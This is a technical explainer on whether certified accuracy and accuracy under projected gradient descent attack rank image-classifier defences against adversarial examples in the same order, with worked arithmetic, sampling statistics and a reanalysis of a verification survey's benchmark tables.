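# Do certified accuracy and accuracy under gradient attack rank defences against adversarial examples in the same order?

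## What the two measurements bound, and when they can rank networks differently

An adversarial example is an input that differs very slightly from an ordinary one but that a machine-learning model gets wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, an attacker can take a handwritten seven that a network classifies correctly and change the brightness of its pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice, so that the network classifies it as a three. Researchers have proposed many defences, and to compare them they need a number for how well a defended network resists attack.

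A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change up to a given size. There are two common ways to estimate it. An experimenter can attack the network and count the images that it still classifies correctly, or run a verifier, a program that tries to prove for each image that no such change could cause an error, and count the proofs. *SoK*, a survey of provable robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), describes the first method as over-estimating robust accuracy and the second as under-estimating it. The 2022 version of the survey reported that, for small and medium-sized models, both measurements put defences in a consistent order. How far the two orders can differ is partly a matter of arithmetic.

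### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for experimenters, requires a precise threat model and adds that the attacker should know how the defence works. In the usual threat model, the attacker acts only after training and can alter only the input. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, call this an evasion attack, to distinguish it from attacks that tamper with the training data. The attacker is also "white-box", meaning that they have the network's architecture and all its parameters, and so can compute how the output responds to changes in any pixel. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs.

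The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm. The most common is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel at once, each by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes over all pixels. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, experimenters often set ε to 0.1 or 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, typical values are 2/255 and 8/255, where 1/255 is one step of an eight-bit brightness scale.

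For a given network, set of test images and perturbation budget, the true robust accuracy, R, is the share of those images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. The allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged, so an image that the network already gets wrong counts against it. R has a definite value, but it is usually unknown because there are too many perturbations to check individually. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and moving each one either up or down by the full budget already gives 2 to the power 784 candidates.

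### Two kinds of defence

An empirical defence is a training method or a change to the model that is meant to resist attacks and comes with no proof. Many of these have had short lives. Chen and Liu describe a cat-and-mouse game in which attackers who knew about a defence later weakened defences that had looked successful. Adversarial training is the important survivor. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out as a problem with two layers: find the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the data, of

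max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all allowed perturbations δ,

where L is the training loss, x an image and y its correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of any size at a bearable cost, so in practice the trainer runs an attack on each batch of images and trains on whatever the attack produces.

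Certified training replaces the attack with a bound. As Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) explain in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, adversarial training minimises a lower estimate of the worst-case loss, because an attack may fail to find the worst perturbation, while certified training minimises an upper bound on that loss. (Some later methods use an approximation to such a bound.) Proofs therefore tend to succeed on networks produced by certified training. The two measurements might rank networks differently because adversarial training works directly on the quantity that attacks measure, while certified training works on the quantity that verifiers measure.

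### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack, for training and for testing, is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Against an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows.

1. Choose a random starting point x + δ, with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would make the network more wrong.
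3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project back into the allowed region. In the ℓ∞ norm this means clipping: a pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value goes back to exactly ε, and one that has left the valid brightness range goes back to the edge of that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of iterations, and stop if the network misclassifies the image.
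6. If it never does, start again from another random point, up to a set number of restarts.

In an example attack, one pixel has an original value of 0.50, the budget is 0.10 and the step is 0.04. If the random start puts the pixel at 0.53 and its gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 0.57 and then to 0.61. The projection returns it to 0.60, where it stays until the gradient changes sign. All the other pixels are updated in the same way at the same time, and each pixel's gradient depends on the current values of the others.

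Accuracy under projected gradient descent depends heavily on the attack's settings. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), a paper on certified training, used 200 iterations and 10 restarts. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, cite a long-standing recommendation of at least 1,000 iterations. They found that an undefended network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, typically misclassified an image after three iterations, but that some images need thousands. On images the attack cannot break, they found that it often ends up cycling among the same few points on the edge of the allowed region. With a fixed step, a run that returns to a point it has already visited will repeat itself forever, so an experimenter can stop it there without changing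 the result.

A failed attack does not rule out an adversarial example, because a run caught in a cycle has stopped searching and the part of the region it never visited may still contain one. Mądry and colleagues argued that this should seldom matter much. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do significantly better. They added that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might still exist. On every network they tested, Tjeng and colleagues later found adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

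Attack accuracy, P, is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. With several attacks or restarts, an image should count as correct only if the network classifies it correctly after every one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends this over reporting only the most successful attack, and the difference can be large. If one attack fools the network on images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another on images 21 to 50, attack accuracy is 70% under each alone but 50% under both. AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, also relies on different attacks fooling the network on different images.

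### What a verifier proves

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. For an image whose correct class is y, the margin over another class k is the score of y minus the score of k. The classifier is right as long as this margin is positive for every k. Let m* be the smallest margin over every other class and every image in the allowed region. If m* is above zero, no attack within the budget can succeed.

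Li and colleagues classify the problem of finding m* exactly as NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network. Many verifiers therefore compute a number m that is guaranteed to be no larger than m*. If m is positive, then m* is too, and the image is certified. If m is negative, m* could still be positive or negative. Suppose the true smallest margin is 0.3, so the image is safe. A verifier that computes a bound of 0.1 certifies the image, but one that computes −0.2 cannot. Such verifiers are called incomplete because they can fail to certify safe images. They are still sound, which Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, explain as never wrongly concluding that a property holds.

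A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves an image safe or produces an adversarial example. For networks of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), it usually works by splitting the problem into cases. Some units receive inputs of only one sign throughout the allowed region, so they are linear there. The rest, whose input can have either sign, are called unstable. The verifier picks an unstable unit, treats positive and negative inputs as separate cases, computes a bound for each, and splits again wherever the bound is too loose. Once it has split every unstable unit, it no longer needs to approximate anything. But the number of cases can double with every split, so verifying a network with many unstable units can take impractically long.

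Experimenters therefore set a time limit. With a limit, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some images undecided. These images don't count towards certified accuracy, C, which is the share of test images that the verifier proves correct under every allowed perturbation. If timeouts counted as safe, C could exceed R and would no longer guarantee anything. The annual verification contest similarly gives no points for a timeout or an "unknown". It awards 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and deducts 150 for a wrong answer, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

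C therefore describes a network together with a verifier and a time allowance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, compared a dozen methods on the same 100 verification problems for a small CIFAR-10 network, allowing each method an hour per problem. One method ran out of time on 68 of them and another on 3. Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, report that on one MNIST network, a verifier that used less compute certified 14% of the images and one that used more certified 22%. The two certified 36% when run in sequence, with a proof from either accepted. Proofs can be combined image by image, as attacks can, because one valid proof is enough to show that an image is safe, just as one successful attack is enough to show that it is unsafe.

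In the extreme case, a verifier certifies nothing, and the 2018 paper on interval bound propagation prints dashes for networks where this happened within the time limit. C is zero for such a network, so it ranks below every network with even one certified image, regardless of its accuracy under attack.

### C ≤ R ≤ P

Consider a single test image. If a verifier has certified it, then the network classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation. If the network does that, then no attack within the budget can have broken it. So the certified images are a subset of the truly robust ones, which are a subset of those that survive the attack. Dividing by the number of images gives

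C ≤ R ≤ P.

The gap, G = P − C, is the share of images that no attack has broken and no verifier has proved safe. Maleki and colleagues give the same interval, from C to P, and treat narrowing it as the whole purpose of verification.

The inequality is guaranteed only when both sides use the same network, images and budget, which is not the case in every published table. Wang and colleagues measured attack accuracy and their own certified accuracy on 200 images, but quoted one competing verifier's results from Dathathri and colleagues, who had used 500, so C ≤ P is not guaranteed between those columns. Rounding can also cause problems. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, counterexamples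 must satisfy the exact limits. Some verifiers, which Li and colleagues call probabilistic, issue certificates that hold only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, so C ≤ R carries the same qualification.

With those conditions in place, take two networks A and B, and let A be the one with the higher attack accuracy.

#### When the orders differ

The pair is discordant if certified accuracy puts B first, so that C_A < C_B. Since C_B can never exceed P_B, this gives

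C_A < C_B ≤ P_B < P_A,

which is to say that B's interval lies strictly inside A's. The reasoning runs equally well backwards, so nesting and discordance are the same thing. Intervals that merely overlap, however much, are never discordant.

It follows that the network with the higher attack accuracy in a discordant pair always has the larger gap. One can say exactly how much larger. Rearranging the definitions gives

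G_A − G_B = (P_A − P_B) + (C_B − C_A),

so the difference between the gaps equals A's lead under attack plus B's lead under verification. Put another way, the orders differ exactly when the difference in gaps is greater than the difference in attack accuracy. If every network in a table had the same gap, the two rankings would have to be identical, even if the gap were enormous and the certificates nearly worthless in themselves. What upsets the ranking is unevenness: some networks are much harder to verify than others, or much harder to attack with the tool in use. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* gives one reason to expect some unevenness on the attack side alone: *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that the relative robustness of two defences against a single attack could change with the budget or with the number of iterations. For binarised networks, whose weights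 take only two values, *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) reports cases in which PGD accuracy fell while verified accuracy rose.

#### When the true order is known

The pair is resolved if the certified accuracy of one network exceeds the attack accuracy of the other. If C_A > P_B, then R_A ≥ C_A > P_B ≥ R_B, so A is more robust on these images, and no future attack or verifier will change that. It also follows that P_A ≥ C_A > P_B ≥ C_B, so both measurements rank A first and a resolved pair cannot be discordant.

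Every discordant pair is therefore unresolved, so when the two measurements disagree, we cannot tell from the accuracies alone which one is right. The measurements can also agree and both be wrong. For example, if A has C = 40 and P = 60, and B has C = 35 and P = 55, both measurements rank A higher, but A's true robust accuracy could be 42 and B's 54.

#### A quick test for a resolved pair

Subtract both sides of C_A > P_B from P_A, and the condition becomes

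P_A − P_B > P_A − C_A.

The two measurements prove which of two networks is more robust exactly when the network with the higher attack accuracy leads by more than the gap between its own attack accuracy and certified accuracy. The other network's gap does not matter. Dathathri and colleagues measured two small MNIST networks on the same 500 images at ε = 0.1. Their adversarially trained network had an attack accuracy of 93.4% and a certified accuracy of 91.0%. The network from certified training had 86.4% and 85.2%. The adversarially trained network leads by 7.0 points in attack accuracy and its gap is only 2.4 points, so it is provably the more robust network on those images.

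#### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that two networks face the same 100 test images with these results.

| Network | Attack accuracy P | Certified accuracy C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| B | 55 | 50 | 5 |

Suppose network A has 60% accuracy under attack and 45% certified accuracy, while network B has 55% and 50%. A leads by 5 points under attack, and B leads by 5 points under verification. B's interval, from 50 to 55, lies within A's, from 45 to 60. The gap between the two measurements is 15 points for A and 5 for B, and the 10-point difference between these gaps equals the sum of the two leads.

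The table doesn't determine which network is more robust. A could be robust on 58 images and B on 52, or A on 47 and B on 53. Both intervals have the midpoint 52.5, but this doesn't show that the networks are equally robust, because the true figures need not lie near the middle. If A's 15 undecided images are undecided because the verifier is weak, A's true figure is close to 60, and if they are undecided because the attack is weak, it is close to 45.

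More work on those 15 images could settle the ranking. If a better verifier certifies 11 or more of them, C_A reaches at least 56 and A definitely ranks higher. If a better attack breaks 11 or more, P_A drops to at most 49 and B definitely ranks higher. Any smaller change would require work on B's 5 undecided images too. For a discordant pair, more work on the network with the wider gap is therefore usually more useful than a third way of ranking the two, which would leave the same images undecided.

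### Measuring agreement over a whole table

Most tables contain more than two networks, and the usual summary of how well two rankings agree is Kendall's tau. Go through all pairs of networks, count those that both measurements put in the same order (concordant) and those that they put in opposite orders (discordant), and compute

tau = (concordant − discordant) / all pairs.

The coefficient is 1 when the two measurements rank the networks in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Five networks make ten pairs, so if two pairs are discordant and the other eight are concordant, the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A pair tied in either measurement counts as neither concordant nor discordant, so under this definition the coefficient cannot reach 1 if there are any ties.

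Tau is easy to over-interpret when few networks are compared. Two unrelated rankings of three networks agree perfectly one time in six. With five networks, they agree perfectly one time in 120, but tau is still 0.6 or higher about 12% of the time, so a tau of 0.6 on five networks is weak evidence that the rankings are related.

Resolved pairs are necessarily concordant, so if a share r of all pairs is resolved, tau cannot fall below 2r − 1. A table with seven resolved pairs out of ten will show a tau of at least 0.4, even if every remaining pair is discordant. An author can raise tau by adding an undefended network whose accuracy under attack is close to zero, because almost every other network will beat it on both measures. That agreement is real, but it doesn't show whether the two measures agree on networks of similar strength, which is the interesting question. Answering it requires looking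 at the unresolved pairs separately.

### Sampling error

For a fixed set of images, C ≤ R ≤ P is exact. But people usually want to compare defences on images of this kind in general. The test images are then a sample, so each accuracy has a sampling error. For an accuracy p (as a fraction) measured on n images drawn at random, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of such measurements fall within roughly two standard errors of the long-run value.

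| Images | 95% margin when accuracy is near 50% | 95% margin when accuracy is near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±2.6 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.6 points |

PGD can be run on all 10,000 images in the MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set, but verifiers are often too slow for that. Wang and colleagues put the time needed to check 200 images with the verifier of Dathathri and colleagues at 5,400 hours on a graphics processor, which explains why so many certified accuracies are based on a few hundred images. One CIFAR-10 network appears in both papers, with an attack accuracy of 55.6% on 500 images in one and 57.5% on 200 in the other. The attack settings may account for part of that difference, but the choice of images alone could easily produce a difference this large. Many published defences that rank next to each other are separated by a smaller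 difference than this.

When two networks are tested on the same images, their sampling errors are related. A smudged four that could be a nine is hard for both, so a sample with many smudged fours lowers both accuracies. The difference between the accuracies depends only on the images that one network classifies correctly and the other does not. Comparing the two margins of error treats the results as if they came from separate samples, so an overlap is not enough to conclude that the networks are indistinguishable.

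A paired test uses only the images that one network gets right under attack and the other does not. Let b be the number that only A gets right, and c the number that only B gets right. If the networks were equally good, each of these images would be as likely to favour one as the other. McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. When the counts are not too small, the test statistic is (b − c) / √(b + c), and an absolute value above about 2 is significant at the conventional 5% level.

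Suppose that A scores 60% and B 55% on the same 500 images, a difference of 25 images. Treated as separate samples, the difference is only 1.6 standard errors. The paired test instead uses b, the number of images only A classifies correctly, and c, the number only B does. If b = 40 and c = 15, the paired statistic is 3.4, and A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If b = 130 and c = 105, the statistic is 1.6, and the lead could easily be due to chance. A table of accuracies gives b − c but not b + c, so running the paired test requires the results for each image.

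Even so, the printed figures are sometimes enough. In the resolved MNIST pair from Dathathri and colleagues, the stronger network is certified on 455 of the 500 images and the weaker one survives attack on 432. In the least favourable case, these are the exact numbers of truly robust images and the two networks fail on entirely different images, so b = 68 and c = 45. The statistic is then 23/√113, or about 2.2, and any overlap in the failures would raise it. The adversarially trained network's lead, which the certificates prove for those 500 images, therefore very probably extends to other digits of the same kind.

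## The survey that reported agreement

In their survey, whose 2022 version appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, Li, Xie and Li claim in a single sentence that certified accuracy and attack accuracy rank defences in the same order. The sentence is part of their advice on choosing a verifier for an existing model. They write that, for small and medium models, the ranking of empirical defences by certified robustness "is consistent with that evaluated by strong empirical attacks such as PGD".

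They present this as their own finding, but they report no rank correlation and don't list the defences they compared. They cite three papers for it. The previous section drew on two of these: Wang and colleagues' paper on the β-CROWN verifier, and Dathathri and colleagues' paper on SDP-FO, a verifier based on semidefinite programming. The third is CROP, a 2022 paper on reinforcement learning, which certifies policies that choose actions rather than certifying image classifiers.

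The survey gives no fixed definition of "small" or "medium". It estimates that complete verifiers can handle about 10,000 neurons and six layers in a network that has had no special training, a size it describes as small for CIFAR-10 and large for MNIST. For networks from certified training, it puts the limit at about 100,000 neurons.

The broader argument for agreement is that attacks and verifiers both bound the same quantity, a network's true robust accuracy, with attacks giving an upper bound and verifiers a lower one. An attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed would itself be a complete verifier, so the gap between the bounds would be zero for every network and the two rankings would have to match. Otherwise, the rankings can differ if the gap varies between networks, and the survey gives a good reason to expect that it does. Verifiers work best on networks with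 particular properties, such as tight linear bounds, and Li and colleagues note that empirical defences do not directly promote those properties. Certified accuracy therefore depends partly on how well a network suits the verifier.

### The survey's benchmark

The survey includes a large benchmark that allows a partial test of the agreement it reports. Li and colleagues trained seven CIFAR-10 architectures, three fully connected (FCNN) and four convolutional (CNN), for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They trained each one twice, once with PGD adversarial training and once with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method. They then ran 17 verifiers on the same 100 test images, allowed 60 seconds per image, and counted every timeout as a failure to certify. They measured accuracy under attack using PGD with random starts and 100 steps of size ε/50.

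The table below gives each network's accuracy under attack and the highest certified accuracy that any of the 17 verifiers reached on it, both in per cent. The neuron counts come from the survey's benchmark website, *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*.

| Architecture | Neurons | Adversarial training: attack | Adversarial training: certified | CROWN-IBP: attack | CROWN-IBP: certified |
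|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNN-A | 50 | 22 | 19 | 28 | 27 |
| FCNN-B | 310 | 23 | 7 | 26 | 25 |
| FCNN-C | 7,178 | 19 | 0 | 34 | 30 |
| CNN-A | 6,254 | 34 | 8 | 34 | 34 |
| CNN-B | 31,242 | 33 | 1 | 39 | 36 |
| CNN-C | 62,474 | 36 | 0 | 40 | 38 |
| CNN-D | 229,898 | 41 | 0 | 31 | 28 |

### Two training methods on the same architecture

Under verification, CROWN-IBP training wins on all seven architectures. Under PGD it wins on five, ties on CNN-A and loses on CNN-D.

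The five agreements are stronger than they look because all five pairs are resolved. On CNN-C, for example, the CROWN-IBP network is certified on 38 images and the adversarially trained one survives attack on only 36, so the CROWN-IBP network is more robust on this sample. The tie on CNN-A is nearly as informative. The CROWN-IBP network is certified on all 34 images where it survived PGD, so its true robust accuracy on the sample is exactly 34%, and the adversarially trained network can at best equal it.

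CNN-D is the only pair that the two measures rank in opposite orders. The adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy lies anywhere from 0% to 41%, and the CROWN-IBP network's lies between 28% and 31%. The adversarially trained network would be proven more robust if a verifier certified 32 of its images, and less robust if an attack broke 14 images beyond those already broken.

Certified training does surprisingly well under PGD, given that adversarial training targets attack accuracy directly. The training schedules may explain part of this. Li and colleagues gave the adversarially trained networks 40 passes over the data and the CROWN-IBP networks 200. The adversarially trained FCNN-C classifies only 26% of unaltered images correctly, against 39% for its CROWN-IBP counterpart, which suggests that the adversarial training went badly. Unequal schedules are common in this literature.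 Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) complain in *CTBench* that researchers evaluate certified training algorithms on different schedules and with under-tuned settings.

*KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) found the opposite for another certified defence, randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier by averaging its predictions over random noise. In tests on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, an alternative to the usual neural-network design, smoothing consistently did worse than adversarial training under PGD, though the two were often close under an ℓ2 attack. So CROWN-IBP's five wins don't show that certified defences in general do better under attack.

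#### A conflicting set of attack figures

The benchmark website also lists PGD accuracy on all 10,000 test images. By that measure, adversarial training leads on six of the seven architectures at 8/255. Using these figures alongside the certified accuracies would put the defences in opposite orders in six of the seven comparisons.

The figures for 100 images are more trustworthy. The website describes both attacks in the same way, but the one on the full test set must have been much weaker. It lowered the accuracy of every CROWN-IBP network by less than one percentage point. On the 100 images, PGD made each of these networks misclassify between 3 and 15 images that it had classified correctly without the attack. If the two attacks were equally strong, one would expect fewer than one such image per network, and chance cannot explain 15. On the full test set, the adversarially trained FCNN-C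 also scores slightly higher under attack (25.9%) than without it (25.2%), which is impossible if images that the network already gets wrong count as failures.

### Ranking the adversarially trained networks

Without the CROWN-IBP networks, the two rankings no longer agree. From most to least robust under PGD, the seven adversarially trained networks are CNN-D, CNN-C, CNN-A, CNN-B, FCNN-B, FCNN-A and FCNN-C. By certified accuracy, FCNN-A comes first, followed by CNN-A, FCNN-B and CNN-B, while CNN-D, which ranks first under PGD, ties for last with CNN-C and FCNN-C at zero.

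Of the 21 pairs, 6 are concordant, 12 are discordant and 3 are tied, so Kendall's tau is −0.29. The two rankings clearly do not agree, but with only seven networks, unrelated rankings could easily produce a tau this far from zero, so it is poor evidence of a real reversal. The seven CROWN-IBP networks, ranked in the same way, have 20 concordant pairs, one tie and a tau of 0.95.

The contrast comes from the gaps between the two accuracies, which are only 0 to 4 points among the CROWN-IBP networks, too small to change the order. Among the adversarially trained networks they range from 3 points on FCNN-A to 41 on CNN-D, and they grow almost in step with the number of neurons. Larger networks tend to rank higher under attack but lower on certified accuracy, because they are harder to verify.

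*Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)* also reports these measurements for a smaller CIFAR-10 budget and two MNIST budgets, with networks trained for each. The next table shows how many pairs are concordant, discordant and tied in all four settings, again using the best verifier for each network.

| Setting | Two training methods, same architecture | Seven adversarially trained networks | Seven CROWN-IBP networks |
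|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5 / 1 / 1 | 6 / 12 / 3 (tau −0.29) | 20 / 0 / 1 (tau 0.95) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 14 / 0 (tau −0.33) | 19 / 1 / 1 (tau 0.86) |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 7 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 14 / 4 (tau −0.52) | 16 / 4 / 1 (tau 0.57) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 6 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 6 / 15 (tau −0.29) | 16 / 3 / 2 (tau 0.62) |

In 28 comparisons of adversarial and certified training on the same architecture, the two measurements agree on the better method in 23 and disagree in 3, all on CIFAR-10 networks with more than 30,000 neurons. Adversarial training leads under both measurements on FCNN-A and FCNN-B at 2/255 and on FCNN-A for MNIST at 0.1, so verification does not always favour certified training. These networks are very small, and the verifiers could finish much of their work on them.

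Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack do not consistently agree even if the survey's claim is taken to cover only small and medium models. Four of the seven architectures have fewer than 10,000 neurons. Among their adversarially trained versions, four pairs are concordant and two discordant at both CIFAR-10 budgets, which is better than the full set, but on MNIST at 0.1 only two pairs are concordant and four are discordant.

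### What the time limit did

Many of the zeros in the benchmark result from the time limit. At 8/255, 15 of the 17 verifiers used the full 60 seconds on every image they tried with the adversarially trained CNN-D. The two that finished use interval bounds, which are fast to compute but usually very loose on networks not trained for them. According to the website, excessive running time is a main cause of zero scores. The two semidefinite verifiers timed out even on the 50-neuron network, although one of the three papers cited for the ranking claim is about a faster verifier of that kind.

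The survey's complete verifier, a mixed-integer method that encodes the network exactly as an optimisation problem, had enough time for almost every image on the adversarially trained version of FCNN-A. It averaged 3.3 seconds on the 33 images that this network classified correctly, or about 110 seconds in total, so it can have timed out on one image at most. It certified 19 images, while 22 survived PGD. At least two of the three remaining images must therefore have adversarial examples that PGD missed, which accounts for most of this network's small gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD.

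Li and colleagues set the limit for practical reasons. At 60 seconds per image, testing one verifier on 100 images for each of 14 networks takes up to about 23 hours, and they put the whole evaluation, with all its settings, at around two and a half months. They also left out β-CROWN and its successor α,β-CROWN, although they name α,β-CROWN as the winner of the 2021 and 2022 verification contests. For adversarially trained networks, the certified column is therefore best read as what 17 mostly older verifiers could prove within 60 seconds per image.

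### One hundred images and one training run

With 100 images, each image counts for one percentage point. FCNN-A and FCNN-B are one image apart under attack, as are CNN-A and CNN-B, and either order could easily change with another sample. But FCNN-A trails each of the four convolutional networks by at least 11 images under attack and leads each of them by at least 11 under verification, so these four discordant pairs do not depend on a few images.

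The order within the resolved pairs of training methods could also easily change outside this sample. On FCNN-B, CNN-B and CNN-C, the certificates prove a lead of only two or three images, which is almost no evidence about other photographs.

An attempt to reproduce the benchmark shows how much the sample can matter. Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024), in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, struggled with obsolete software and got 16 tests to run more or less successfully. They could not reproduce the survey's "empirical robust accuracy", which means accuracy under PGD in the survey, though Maleki and Adibi use the term for the share of images that a verifier certifies. They also reported discrepancies in clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly, for the MNIST version of FCNN-C. For the network from CROWN-IBP training at 0.3, the website gave 35.87% and they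 obtained 28%. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 83.27% and 78%.

These discrepancies arose because Moulton and colleagues compared their accuracies on 100 sampled images with the website's figures for the full test set of 10,000, which include the 35.87% and 83.27%. The website's separate table for the sample gives 28% and 78%, and it exactly matches all five accuracies they obtained. They took the differences for a failure of reproducibility, but these are mostly sampling error, of nearly eight points in the worst case.

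Li and colleagues trained each network only once, so their results also depend on chance in training. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) trained ten networks per dataset that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Each network was stopped at the same test accuracy and verified on 100 inputs with α,β-CROWN and a five-minute limit. Certified robustness varied greatly between seeds. These networks had ordinary training, so the result may not carry over in full to adversarially trained ones, but it is a reason to distrust small differences between single runs.

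### Several defences on one architecture

Even with unlimited time and images, these comparisons would not quite test the survey's claim, which is about empirical defences. The benchmark contains only one, adversarial training with PGD, and no two networks in the certified accuracy tables differ only in their empirical defence. The comparison on the same architecture is between adversarial training and a certified defence, and the ranking of seven adversarially trained networks compares architectures.

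The website has data that come closer. For each architecture, Li and colleagues also trained one network without a defence and two adversarially, one for a small budget and one for a large budget. They measured certified accuracy at a different budget for each network, so those accuracies aren't comparable. But they also measured two radii for each image, the largest budget at which a verifier could certify it within 120 seconds and the smallest at which PGD found an adversarial example. Averages of these radii can be compared across all three networks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* recommends comparing defences by a curve of accuracy against budget, and an average radius condenses such a curve into one number.

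The CIFAR-10 results follow, in units of 1/255. Each cell gives the best average certified radius and then the average radius at which PGD succeeded.

| Architecture | Undefended | Adversarial training at 2/255 | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNN-A | 5.1, 5.7 | 6.4, 7.9 | 12.1, 15.5 |
| FCNN-B | 2.9, 5.5 | 3.7, 8.6 | 5.4, 15.8 |
| FCNN-C | 1.1, 6.0 | 0.8, 9.3 | 1.2, 19.6 |
| CNN-A | 1.7, 3.5 | 2.6, 7.2 | 5.2, 15.2 |
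| CNN-B | 0.8, 2.6 | 1.6, 6.6 | 2.9, 13.1 |
| CNN-C | 0, 4.2 | 0, 7.9 | 0, 14.9 |
| CNN-D | 0, 1.8 | 0, 5.5 | 0, 12.0 |

Here the two measurements agree on almost all untied pairs. Each architecture gives three pairs, for a total of 21. The measurements put 14 of these in the same order and one in the opposite order, and the other six are tied because the verifiers certified nothing. On MNIST, 18 pairs are in the same order and three are tied. The averages appear to cover only images that the network classifies correctly, which overstates the results of networks with low clean accuracy. If they are rescaled to all 100 images, the measurements disagree on two of the MNIST pairs but still agree on 30 of the 33 untied pairs overall.

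This supports the claim better than anything in the survey's printed table. It also fits the explanation in terms of gaps, because holding the architecture fixed removes the differences in size that made some networks much harder to verify than others. But the test is easy, because the average radius at which PGD succeeds grows by more than a third from each network to the next stronger one on the same architecture. Competing defences are usually much closer together, and the only defences compared here are two strengths of adversarial training.

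## Nearly exact verification of small networks by mixed-integer programming

On the survey's larger adversarially trained networks, the verifiers left most images undecided. A complete verifier with enough time decides every image, so any remaining gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from adversarial examples that the attack missed. Tjeng and colleagues (2017, published at ICLR 2019) came close to deciding every image on several small MNIST networks. They rewrote each verification problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passed it to a commercial solver.

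### The encoding

Most of a ReLU network is already linear. The input to each unit is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and an ℓ∞ budget is just a lower and an upper limit on each pixel. The exception is the ReLU itself, y = max(x, 0). Suppose its input x always lies between l and u. Only an unstable unit, with l below 0 and u above it, needs an extra variable a, which must be either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

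y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

When a is 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. When a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x.

For example, a unit might read two pixels, p and q, and compute x = 2p − 3q + 0.9. The pixels start at 0.5 and 0.6, so x starts at 0.1. With a budget of 0.1, x can move by up to 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 in either direction, which gives l = −0.4 and u = 0.6. The last two inequalities become y ≤ 0.6a and y ≤ x + 0.4(1 − a). With a budget of 0.01, x would stay between 0.05 and 0.15, so the unit would be stable and need no switch.

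The program also includes the constraint that some wrong class scores higher than the correct one. If the solver finds values that satisfy every constraint, the pixel values among them are an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, the image is safe.

The solver starts by letting every switch take any value from 0 to 1. This makes the problem an ordinary linear program, which is quick to solve but allows outputs the network cannot produce. In the example, the correct output at x = 0.1 is 0.1, but setting a to 0.5 allows any output up to 0.3. If this looser problem has no solution, the image is safe. Otherwise the solver splits the problem into two cases by fixing one switch at 0 and then at 1.

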